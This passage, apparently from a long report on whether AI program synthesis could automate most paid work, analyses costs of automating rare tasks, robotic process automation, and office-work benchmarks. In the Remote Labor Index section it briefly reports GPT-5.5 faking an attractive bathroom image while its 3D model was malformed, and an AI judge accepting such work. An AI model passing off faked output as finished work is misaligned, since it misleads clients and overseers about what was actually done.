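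A longer run suggests that the advantage is mainly a head start. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and new ones reached 0.61, a difference not statistically significant. When the researchers began with an existing expert-designed grader, the system raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The foundation models, tasks and scoring rules stayed fixed, and progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. When the system could rewrite its rule for choosing parents, it did better than when parents were chosen at random but worse than when it used the researchers' rule, though neither difference was significant. The system also had graded examples in every field. For Olympiad grading, it had 100 for practice and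 another 100 for choosing between versions, each with a reference solution and marking guidelines. The clerk's firm could probably collect that many invoices, but not that many disputes with an agreed best outcome.

### Whether abilities rise together

If different abilities rise together as models improve, a lack of direct transfer from coding might matter less, because the next model would be better at everything anyway.

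*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI in late 2025, found that one common factor, a single number for each model, explained much of the difference between models' scores. A second, smaller factor separated models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, Claude models in particular, from models with the opposite strengths.

A common factor in benchmark scores doesn't show that coding practice improves other skills, because a developer with more chips, data and staff can train a model on coding, law and medicine at the same time and raise all three scores. Predictions based on that factor would probably overestimate how much a loop that trains only on code would improve a model's other skills.

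A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. Horizons differ between fields more in length than in growth rate. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the leading models had horizons of roughly one to a few hours for software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing at a broadly similar rate. These figures are over a year old and out of date. But if two horizons double equally often and one starts 64 times shorter, it stays six doublings behind, which is two years if each doubling takes four months.

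The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. It gives a system small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

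Astra's higher score of 99.9% came from a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long game. That score may be the fairer one for judging whether general intelligence exists, because the program writer and everything it can call count as one system. It would not be fair if OpenAI had designed those features with these games in mind.

Even on the lower score, such a fast rise casts some doubt on a claim that depends on general intelligence staying out of reach for some time. However, a game responds to every move immediately and shows clearly when the player has won, while a new clerk might wait months to find out whether she handled a supplier well.

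### Reed's argument that work leaves too little to practise on

In his essay, Reed argues that automated AI research would run out of things to practise on. He thinks models become good at what they practise, and that AI companies have practice material for very few kinds of work. Programmers have left an enormous public record of the work itself, while most other jobs have left only descriptions and advice. He writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B", meaning a company's second large round of investment.

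Reed's example is the card game Dominion. There is plenty of strategy advice online, and Claude can write persuasively about the game, but Reed says it plays rather badly. He compares training on such advice to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. To show how much the lack of a record matters, he asks how good models would be at coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching the present level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

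Some of the missing data, he adds, does not exist yet. Customers, for example, reveal how they will respond to a new product only when somebody offers it to them. He credits this point to the economists Hayek and von Mises, who used it against central planning. To make its systems good at most jobs, and not just better at their benchmarks, an AI company would therefore have to put them to work across the economy or build parts of that economy itself.

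Reed argues against the idea that superintelligence could emerge quickly from an isolated data centre. The claim that self-improving program synthesis could automate most labour is less ambitious, because it doesn't require isolation. A firm that automates invoice matching supplies real invoices and corrections, so each deployment can produce the practice data for the next version. If Reed is right, automation would spread as fast as firms adopt it and agree to share their records. That is consistent with program-writing systems taking over work one task at a time while general intelligence stays out of reach.

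### How well the argument survives the replies

People learn jobs without seeing millions of cases, so better learning algorithms might let models do the same. Reed answers that even a thousandfold improvement is useless if there is no relevant data, and he thinks past gains in efficiency came largely from better data. But jobs rarely come with no relevant data. A new clerk has a manual, a few old files and a colleague to ask, and those are available to a machine too. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose after Reed's essay, which means models can learn unfamiliar games with little or no prior practice, unless developers trained them on close imitations. This weakens his case more for tasks with quick, clear feedback than for other tasks.

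A company could build simulated offices for models to practise in. Reed objects that a system has no way to measure its improvement at a job if the simulation's builders don't understand that job. Ritchie and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, since practice on constructed office tasks helped with tools and problems that the builders hadn't included. The hyperagents likewise learned to make a simulated robot jump after practising only on walking. But the researchers tested all these gains in other constructed settings, where a supplier's response to late payment, for example, would depend on what the designer believed about suppliers.

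His point about unknown preferences applies strongly to launching a product or running for office, but only weakly to checking whether an invoice adds up, because arithmetic doesn't depend on how anyone responds.

A system that learned on the job as quickly as a good new employee wouldn't need practice data in advance. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could develop such a learning method, because they would need a wide range of real problems to test it on. *Hyperagents* is a small counterexample, because improvement methods developed in two fields worked in a third. However, all three fields had fixed tasks that could be scored quickly, unlike the work Reed has in mind. A system that learned most jobs this way would also pass the test for general intelligence, so it wouldn't support the claim that most labour could be automated without it.

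Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, takes the most literal approach, building practice tasks one at a time. Reed reports that an engineer there spends about a week on an environment that corrects one failure seen in a leading model. He finds it hard to believe that anyone could reach superintelligence through a long series of such fixes. Mechanize seems to expect the training to generalise, as earlier training on text did, but Reed says he has seen no compelling evidence of that. Three months later, Ritchie and colleagues published evidence of generalisation. Training on 363 tasks produced a 17.5-point gain on unseen office tasks, so an environment evidently does more than correct a single failure.

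Even slow repairs might be enough to automate most labour. Suppose the economy contains 20,000 kinds of task, and each needs 100 environments that take an engineer a week apiece to build. That is two million weeks of work, or about 40,000 engineer-years. At $500,000 a year, it would cost $20 billion, less than 0.2% of what American employers pay in wages and salaries each year. If half of the gain on each task carried over to similar ones, the cost would be lower.

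The estimate leaves out computing and the people who know the work. If nobody can say how to score the settlement of a supplier dispute, an engineer can't build an environment for that task in a week, and Reed's argument is strongest for tasks like this. The estimate also assumes that somebody has listed the 20,000 kinds of task, though many may come up once a year in a few hundred offices.

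## What it costs to automate the many rare tasks

A task that comes up once a year in one office is rarely worth automating, even if everyone there knows exactly how to do it. Building the task program costs the same whether it runs five times or five million times. Firms have therefore automated common tasks such as payroll and left people to do many rarer ones, which each take little time but add up to a lot of work.

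### When a task program pays for itself

Let F be the cost of building a task program, including its specification and verifier, and let n be the number of times the firm will use the program before replacing it. Automation pays when

F/n + running cost + checking cost + upkeep < labour cost

where every term is an amount per use.

Suppose an hour of the accounts-payable clerk's time costs her firm $30. She spends about 500 hours a year matching invoices, so a program that matched them could save the firm up to $75,000 over five years, enough to justify spending a good deal on building it. The customs bill in the wrong currency takes her twenty minutes once a year, so a program for it could save at most $50 over five years, which is less than an hour of an analyst's time would cost. But if 10,000 firms had the same problem and could share one program, it could save them up to $500,000 in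 total.

### A worked case

As an invented example, suppose the economy contains a million task variants and each variant's number of uses is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common comes up a tenth as often as the first. The most common has 10 million uses over a program's lifetime, and each automated use saves $4 after running and checking costs.

A program for the variant at rank k then has 10,000,000/k uses and saves $40,000,000/k. This exceeds the building cost F as long as k is no more than 40,000,000/F. If a program costs $50,000 to build, the first 800 variants are worth automating. Their share of all uses is

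(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/800) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000)

A sum of this kind up to K is roughly ln K + 0.577, so the share is 7.26/14.39, or about 50%. The same steps give the other rows:

| Building cost | Programs worth building | Share of uses automated |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 800 | 50% |
| $5,000 | 8,000 | 66% |
| $500 | 80,000 | 82% |

Each tenfold fall in the cost of building a program adds about 16 percentage points to coverage. Total spending on building stays at $40 million because ten times as many programs become worth having. The rarest variant has only ten uses, so to cover everything, each program would have to cost $40 or less to build.

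These results depend heavily on the length and shape of the tail, meaning the long run of rare variants, and on upkeep:

| Building cost | Original case | Ten million variants | Flatter tail | With $2,000 a year of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 50% | 43% | 0.5% | 49% |
| $5,000 | 66% | 57% | 6% | 59% |
| $500 | 82% | 71% | 58% | 61% |

The flatter tail has the same total number of uses as the original case, but uses fall with the square root of rank, so the hundredth variant is a tenth as common as the first. Hardly any of the work is worth automating at $50,000, and even at $5,000 narrow automation looks like a failure. A further tenfold fall in cost, to $500, makes most of the work worth automating.

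The last column adds upkeep for each program over five years. With upkeep included, cutting the building cost soon stops raising the share of uses worth automating, which would be only 62% even if programs cost nothing to build. Checking matters less in this example. If checking cost another $2 per use, the saving would halve, which has the same effect as doubling the building cost and lowers the original shares by about five percentage points.

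The labour claim holds if programs can do a little more than half of all work, measured by wages, so people could still do the rarest tasks. But the shares above apply only to work that somebody can specify and check. If 60% of all work is of this kind, spread evenly over common and rare tasks, programs would automate about 49% of the total at a building cost of $500.

### Computer vision at 2022 prices

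Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, applied a similar rule to computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. They identified 414 visual tasks in non-farm American businesses, such as checking that a tray holds the right items. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a replacement system would have to be, estimated the cost of such a system, and compared it with the cost of the workers.

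The researchers give the example of a bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save $14,000 a year. The researchers assumed that a vision system would cost $1,765,000 to engineer and $242,840 a year afterwards, so the bakery would lose a great deal of money. Across all firms, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay that went to vision tasks.

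They also tried a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, in which a system costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. The share rose only to 49%. Maintenance makes up more than three quarters of the five-year cost in this case, so cheaper building alone would not have raised the share much further.

Sharing systems between firms made far more automation worthwhile than cheap engineering did. If one system could do a given task for the whole country, 88% of vision pay would be worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen quickly, because a supplier has to win over many firms, which may not want to hand over the data the system needs. They also found that costs have to fall exponentially for the share worth automating to rise linearly. This matches the original worked case and is some evidence against the flatter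 tail, at least for vision.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers took their engineering costs from a case study of one project, which wasn't a vision system, and applied them to every task. Coding agents can now do much of that engineering. The researchers also assumed that a firm had to train a model further for each task, but current general models can interpret many images without further training. They doubted that general models could replace specialised ones, and gave the example of a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs. A current model might be able to do this if the firm gave it the parts catalogue, though someone would have to test this.

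*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, allows for firms automating part of a task. It estimates that firms acting alone would automate work accounting for 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, or 96.7% if all the firms in an industry group shared systems. The two models differ, and the newer one still takes its engineering costs from the older study, so the drop from 23% to 10.8% doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive.

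They mainly argue that accuracy gets steeply more expensive as it approaches 100%. A firm may therefore do best to stop at a system that handles most of a task and pay people to do the rest. This is compatible with the labour claim, since a program that does 90% of a task still adds 90% of the task's pay to the automatable share. But people must still do the other 10%, and firms may find it hard to cut a job down to scattered minutes of work.

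### Software robots and their upkeep

Robotic process automation (RPA) is probably the closest precedent for covering office work with narrow programs. A software robot, or bot, follows fixed rules to click and type in a firm's existing systems as an employee would, so the firm doesn't have to replace those systems. In *Process Mining and RPA*, van der Aalst calls it "the poor man's workflow management solution".

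Robotic process automation (RPA) was supposed to automate rarer tasks than conventional software does. *Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst, 2018) divides work by how often similar cases occur. Conventional software handles the most frequent cases, RPA suits work that is repetitive but too infrequent to justify conventional software, and people handle the rare exceptions.

Organisations still looked for tasks that filled many hours. *Assessing the State of Federal Robotic Process Automation (RPA)* (2022) counted almost 1,000 automations in 49 American government programmes. Together they had freed almost 1.5 million hours, or about 1,500 hours each. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, wanted each bot to free about 2,000 hours, roughly one employee's working year. Its 75 bots averaged 3,400, according to GovernmentCIO Media & Research's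 *GSA’s RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption*. The clerk's customs bill takes a third of an hour a year, so the GSA's target is 6,000 times as large.

Even these savings are uncertain. GSA's inspector general found in 2023 that the agency had no adequate evidence for the savings it claimed from its bots.

Building and maintaining bots has often cost more than buyers expected. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (2024) describes a hospital and a large company where RPA took 12 to 18 months to set up, started with 60% accuracy and needed several full-time employees to maintain it. The consultancy EY reported in *Get ready for robotic process automation* that it had seen 30–50% of first projects fail. But McKinsey's *To succeed with bots, humans need to play a bigger role* describes processes that firms automated in a few weeks, with savings of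 nearly 80%, provided they had the right people. Both consultancies advise on such projects, so they have reason to stress how much skill the work takes.

Bots need so much upkeep because they depend on the details of other people's software. If the maker of a purchasing system moves a button, every bot that clicks on it may fail. This is especially bad for rare tasks. If the system changes once a year and the task comes up once a year, the firm may have to repair the bot before every use.

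An AI agent that reads the screen should handle a moved button better than a scripted bot, but it costs more to run. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) had a bot and an agent each download a doctor's breast-scan reports from a laboratory's website. The bot was 13 times faster and slightly more accurate. It cost 3 cents per report, compared with 18.7 cents for the agent.

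The difference is only 15.7 cents per report, so the bot's lower running cost saved about $11 on each download of the doctor's 71 reports. An hour of extra programming or repair would cancel that saving. At this volume, a firm should choose whichever is cheaper to build and maintain. The experiment doesn't show which that is, because Schulz and colleagues left building costs out of their figures and the website's layout didn't change during the test.

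### What a task program costs now

Writing the code has become very cheap. In *EVM-QuestBench* (2026), models wrote short scripts for blockchain transactions, and a run of 107 tasks cost between $0.06 and $14.16 depending on the model, or at most about 13 cents per task. The models were weaker at tasks with several steps. Translating old business programs from COBOL to Python costs more. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) reports that, for one category of program, each successful translation cost about $40 when ordinary code controlled the procedure and over $140 when a language model did. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the 16,000-line program from its behaviour for $251.

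As with the clerk's invoices, a program also saves the cost of calling a model for every case. But estimates of this saving can leave out a lot. For example, the cost formula for web tasks in *Agentic Compilation* (2026) omits the cost of rewriting the program when the website changes and the cost of the person who specifies the task.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares using a model to write a program once with sending the model every request, for simple requests that must be turned into the right function call. Writing the program took 9,600 tokens and sending each request to the model took 552, so the program used fewer tokens overall after about 17 requests. At a million requests a month, the program would cost $555, nearly all of it for ordinary computing, compared with $22,000 for the model.

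A break-even point of seventeen uses would make almost all the rare tasks worth automating, but it includes only the cost of tokens. The model costs about 2.15 cents per request at that volume. If a person spends one hour at $50 writing the specification, the program needs about 2,300 more requests to recover that cost. Trooskens and colleagues themselves say that the problem of specifying the work "remains fundamental".

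The cost of building a program today might therefore realistically be almost all people's time. Suppose an agent writes a program for $10, an analyst spends four hours specifying it at $60 an hour, and an expert spends four hours correcting the test cases at the same rate. The total is $490, and the code is 2% of that. Making program writing a thousand times cheaper would save less than $10. Cutting the human time to one hour would reduce the total to $70, and at that cost 96% of uses in the original worked case would be worth automating, before upkeep.

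To extend automation to much rarer tasks, self-improvement would therefore have to reduce the work of specifying, checking and maintaining programs. Coding agents can probably reduce maintenance where good tests exist, because they can repair a program and rerun its tests. For a rare task, though, somebody still has to notice that the program has stopped working, and there may be only a few old cases to test it on.

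### Barnett's objection to Drexler

Drexler expected automation to arrive as a growing collection of specialised services. Matthew Barnett objects that this picture leaves out how much of the cost tasks can share when they use the same foundation model.

His example uses deliberately huge numbers. Suppose automating each task separately costs $1 trillion. Companies would start with the most profitable tasks and reach the others only as the economy grew. Now suppose developers can instead build a general system for $999 billion and adapt it to any task for $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten cost $1.009 trillion instead of $10 trillion, and a thousand cost about $2 trillion instead of $1,000 trillion.

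Automation would then come suddenly, because almost all tasks would become worth automating soon after somebody built the general system, and almost none would be before then. Barnett calls this one big "lump" and contrasts it with the many small ones Robin Hanson expects.

He qualifies this conclusion because generality comes in degrees, and each new model is somewhat more general than the last. He also expects developers to make smaller, specialised versions of general models, since these cost less to run. Translation could use a small model, while managing a company might need the most general one available.

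The example assumes that adapting the system is cheap for every task. In the worked case, a general model would automate all the rare tasks only if its cost per task, including checking and upkeep, fell to about $40. If it still needed $500 of human attention per task, it would reach only the same 82% as a program-writing system with that cost.

### Whether program synthesis shares costs in the same way

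Barnett's arithmetic doesn't require a general system. If G is the shared cost and F the cost of each task, N tasks cost

G + N × F

A program writer has the same cost structure. Developers pay once to build it, and each task program then costs only F. The total cost depends on how much of the work on each task the shared cost covers.

A supplier using program synthesis can also reuse parts across programs, such as code that connects to common accounting systems, a library for handling currencies, and standard tests for payments. The customs program would then be a small addition to them. The supplier could also sell thousands of small programs in one package, so that each firm makes one purchase instead of thousands. This would remove part of the selling problem that Svanberg and colleagues describe. Ordinary business software already covers many uncommon tasks this way.

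Knowledge is harder to share without a general model. Trooskens and colleagues also tested programs on 5,680 invoices from many suppliers. A program that used only pattern-matching rules extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. A program that called Claude Opus 4.5 to read the fields extracted 80%, the same as using the model for everything. Its fixed code handled the procedure, and the general model supplied the understanding of invoices.

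A smaller model trained only to read invoices might do as well, though the researchers didn't test one. This approach makes sense for invoices because they are so common that every firm receiving them could share the cost. It would make much less sense for rare documents like the customs agent's bills, because somebody would have to collect examples and train a model for each kind, and a general model can already read most of them.

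If the general model were capable enough, it could also handle tasks that nobody has listed. It could deal with the customs bill when it arrived, without anyone having to decide whether to create a program for such bills. A program writer that found and specified these tasks itself would have the same advantage, but it would be close to passing the test for general intelligence.

Cheap program synthesis can therefore provide enough sharing for common and moderately rare tasks, but probably not for the rarest ones. Whether that covers most paid work depends mainly on how the work is spread across common and rare tasks, and on how many hours of human help each program needs. Present systems don't separate the two kinds of sharing, because the best program writers are foundation models. Barnett's own rough guess is that a model general enough to automate almost everything may need between 100,000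 and 10 billion times as much training compute as one that can barely automate a few valuable tasks. This leaves some room for the claim, because models somewhere in that range might write and maintain programs cheaply while still needing people to explain the work.

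## How much real work is automated so far

In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a sample of real freelance projects well enough for a client to accept the result. By November 2026, the best score on the same benchmark was 41.3%. Scores on other benchmarks of office work range from about a quarter to three quarters, while surveys of firms show much slower change.

### The Remote Labor Index

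The freelance projects belong to the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built to measure the automation rate. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, any input files, and the professional's finished work. For one project, the freelancer made a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds. The freelancers took a mean of 29 hours per project and a median of 11.5.

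An agent gets the brief and the files and can't ask questions. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators fail a project as soon as they find a flaw that makes it unusable. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that an agent could satisfy every item and still produce amateurish work.

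The first six agents completed between 0.8% and 2.5% of the projects, and did worse when measured by value. Manus, the best agent, completed projects worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%. This is closer to a share of the wage bill than the completion rate is.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 successfully completed 15.8% of freelance projects, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, because evaluators had judged only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model. 16.1% of 218 is 35 successes and 15.8% of 240 is 38, so the evaluators probably judged the last 22 projects later and accepted three. The 15.8% figure also appears on Scale AI's leaderboard, *Remote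 Labor Index (RLI)*, and is the better one to use.

Newer models have since passed it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it published scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, as Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. These scores correspond to 99, 51 and 50 of 240 projects. Anthropic was advertising its own model, so the comparison should be treated with some caution until the index's developers publish it themselves.

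More time, money and tools explain part of the rise. In the first tests, the computer-use agents had an hour per project, and an average attempt cost $2.34. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a graphics processor when they needed one, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

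Automation is not obviously cheaper than a freelancer at that price. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professional. The real cost was lower, because the developers set the budget so that most projects would finish within it. With a 41.3% success rate, the same spending would be about $360 per success.

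The best score has doubled roughly every three months, but from 41.3% it can double only once more without exceeding 100%. Hinchcliffe also warns against projecting the trend to 2030.

### What the index leaves out, and how far to trust its judges

The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for a result, all of which would probably be hard for an agent. But they also excluded content writing, because AI could already do much of it, and back-end software development, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser. The index therefore leaves out some of the hardest and some of the easiest remote work, and nobody knows which omission affects the results more.

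In the original study, evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This proves little because almost every project failed, and two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues provided more convincing evidence by re-examining every accepted project and a random 50 comparisons. They found no good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample of 50, however, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time.

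Checking was also quick, taking evaluators 11.4 minutes on average, less than 1% of the average time the work had taken. Clients who could check work that fast would keep nearly all the labour that automation saves, but the evaluators had a finished professional version to compare with, which clients won't have if they don't hire a professional. Poor work is also quick to reject, and Mazeika and colleagues expect checking to take longer as agents improve.

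The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead of people. It tuned the judge on four older models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human one, then gave it work from two models it had never seen:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Even if the AI judge accepted everything that people accepted, a client would refuse about two thirds of the GPT-5.5 work it passed. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to catch this, and agents are still weak at using such software.

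The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help developers compare them. But a self-improvement loop that used it as a verifier would reward a lot of bad work. A firm that wants to automate this kind of project still has to pay people to judge the results.

### Whether work done through code leads

If program synthesis is the route to automation, agents should do best on projects they can complete by writing code. The published results don't show whether they do. Mazeika and colleagues don't report automation rates by type of work, and the best agent succeeded on only six projects, which is too few to compare 23 categories.

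The reported successes include building interactive data charts, which agents did by writing code, and collecting data from websites. But most involved sound or images, such as separating a singer's voice from the backing music or designing a logo, for which the agents could use specialised generators.

Some indirect evidence suggests that code helps. GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through a command line and two when it operated a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, though a difference of two projects could easily be luck. Some agents also produced web games that worked but looked unprofessional, so their programming was better than their visual design. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance projects, while Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that it scored 65.5% on APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty,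 so the gap doesn't measure how much easier code is.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that would take a person longer, so a project's length doesn't explain whether agents succeed. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

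Mazeika and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that many failures came from agents that couldn't check and fix their own work. This was especially true in architecture, games and web design, where checking means looking at or using the result. An agent can run a script and read the error message, but it may not notice that a house has changed shape between two drawings. This fits the idea that checkable work gets automated first, and suggests that agents should find an accounts-payable clerk's invoices easier than most of the freelance projects.

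### GDPval, APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam

Three other benchmarks cover more ordinary office work. Brand and Burnham compared two of them with the Remote Labor Index in February 2026:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 240 projects, mostly from freelancers | 1,320 tasks that experts devised, from 44 occupations | 480 tasks that experts devised, from banking, consulting and corporate law |
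| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
| Judge | People, who compare the work with a professional's | Experts, who compare the work with a professional's | An AI model with a list of facts to check |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on work tasks from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. A typical task is to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list, as an account manager would. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to a human professional's on 60% of tasks and called a tie on 14%, for a total of 74%.

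OpenAI has since developed GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but that gain doesn't show how close either model comes to a professional. A version from outside OpenAI rates models only against one another, so there is no human rating to compare with the 1,861 that *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives for Opus 5.

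APEX-Agents used language models to make its tasks harder, so the 30% result may understate how well agents would do on typical office work. The result is also nine months old, and current models would probably do better.

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of professional assignments that take several steps. On the tasks that Fable 5 answered itself, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Fable 5 passed 22.8%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

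In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the benchmark's partial-credit measure, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. It was also 5.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. These figures put GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 almost level, although Fable's score covers 113 of the 122 tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. Either benchmark alone would mislead a forecaster about how the two models compare at work in general.

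Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from a standard list of occupations. They think AI's effects will be concentrated in a few fields, so their own benchmark covers areas such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for a buyer who wants to know what the most expensive models are good for, but testing whether AI could do most paid work requires a sample that resembles the whole economy.

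### Why the scores are so far apart

One reason the scores differ is that some benchmarks leave less of the preparation to the agent. GDPval gives the agent a clear request and only the files it needs, while in APEX-Agents the agent has to find the right files among half-finished projects and documents about other clients. But the Remote Labor Index also supplies only what is needed, and its scores in February were by far the lowest. Its projects were longer, and most required images, sound or 3D models, which agents handled worse than text.

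The result also depends on what the judge is asked. Suppose an agent and a professional each write a ten-page valuation of a company, and the agent's is better organised but gets the debt wrong. A GDPval expert who misses the error, or thinks the professional's valuation has worse faults, may still prefer the agent's. An APEX-Agents grader would mark the agent down on every listed fact that depends on the debt, and a client who relied on the valuation would reject it.

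Scores that give partial credit can be much higher than the share of assignments completed. On SWE-CoWork, coding agents passed most of the tests but finished few assignments. By contrast, on a legal benchmark that OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra, a submission with one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure.

Neither approach is right for every job. A client can correct a typing error in a report in a few seconds, so failing the whole report would understate the labour saved, but a building plan with one wrong wall might be worthless. Ideally, a benchmark would measure the labour saved as the time a person would have taken to do the whole job, minus the time they need to make the automated work acceptable.

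### Why a high score would not mean that a profession is automated

Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores higher on these benchmarks to be more useful, but they argue that even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could do whole digital professions. In each benchmark, the agent receives one fixed request, works alone and hands in one set of files. Employees spend much of their time finding out what someone wants, responding to comments, and keeping track of several jobs and the firm's policies. Brand and Burnham therefore predict that workers would do less work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

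The labour claim is about tasks rather than professions, so agents that could produce every report, drawing and spreadsheet would still automate much of the work it covers. But someone has to write each brief, and the benchmarks don't measure that time. The Remote Labor Index, for example, scores agents on projects that clients had already defined. A fair estimate of the labour saved would subtract the time spent writing the brief, checking the work and fixing any errors.

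Epoch AI tested part of this argument on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks the organisation does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held their work to the same standards as its employees'. In October, the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

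That is a high score if partial credit counts, but Epoch wouldn't have accepted the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later test of six models, none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general capabilities index. Epoch is a small research organisation whose work is unusually hard to specify, so these results probably have little bearing on accounts-payable offices. They are more relevant to managers, analysts and designers, who earn a large share of total wages.

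### Reliability is separate from accuracy

A benchmark score measures how often a system succeeds, but a firm also needs to know which tasks it will succeed on. Narayanan's agent with 70% accuracy is useful for automation only if it fails on the same tasks each time.

Repeating each task helps to show whether failures follow such a pattern. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of finding and calculating figures from real spreadsheets and reports. At one extreme, the model would always get the same 62.5% right and always fail on the rest, so a firm that learned which questions it could answer could stop checking them. At the other extreme, the model would have a 91% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. Its accuracy would then be 91% rather than 62.5%, but the firm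 would have to check every answer.

An agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts gets all five attempts right on only 17% of tasks if its failures are spread evenly across tasks. The Remote Labor Index can't show whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated on particular tasks, because its score counts one submission per project.

Narayanan's group at Princeton measures reliability in four parts, which are easiest to see in the clerk's office:

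- **Consistency.** The agent makes the same decision when it sees the same invoice twice.
- **Robustness.** It still makes the right decision if the supplier words the email differently or the ledger takes a long time to respond.
- **Predictability.** Its stated confidence is low on the invoices it gets wrong, so the firm can send those to the clerk.
- **Safety.** When it does fail, the damage is small. Holding a good invoice for a day is a much cheaper mistake than paying a forger.

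Predictability may matter most for automating part of a job. If an agent processed 70% of invoices correctly and flagged the rest, a firm could automate 70% of the work immediately. Narayanan's estimate of how slowly reliability improves may now be too pessimistic, because it predates the models of autumn 2026.

### What has changed in workplaces

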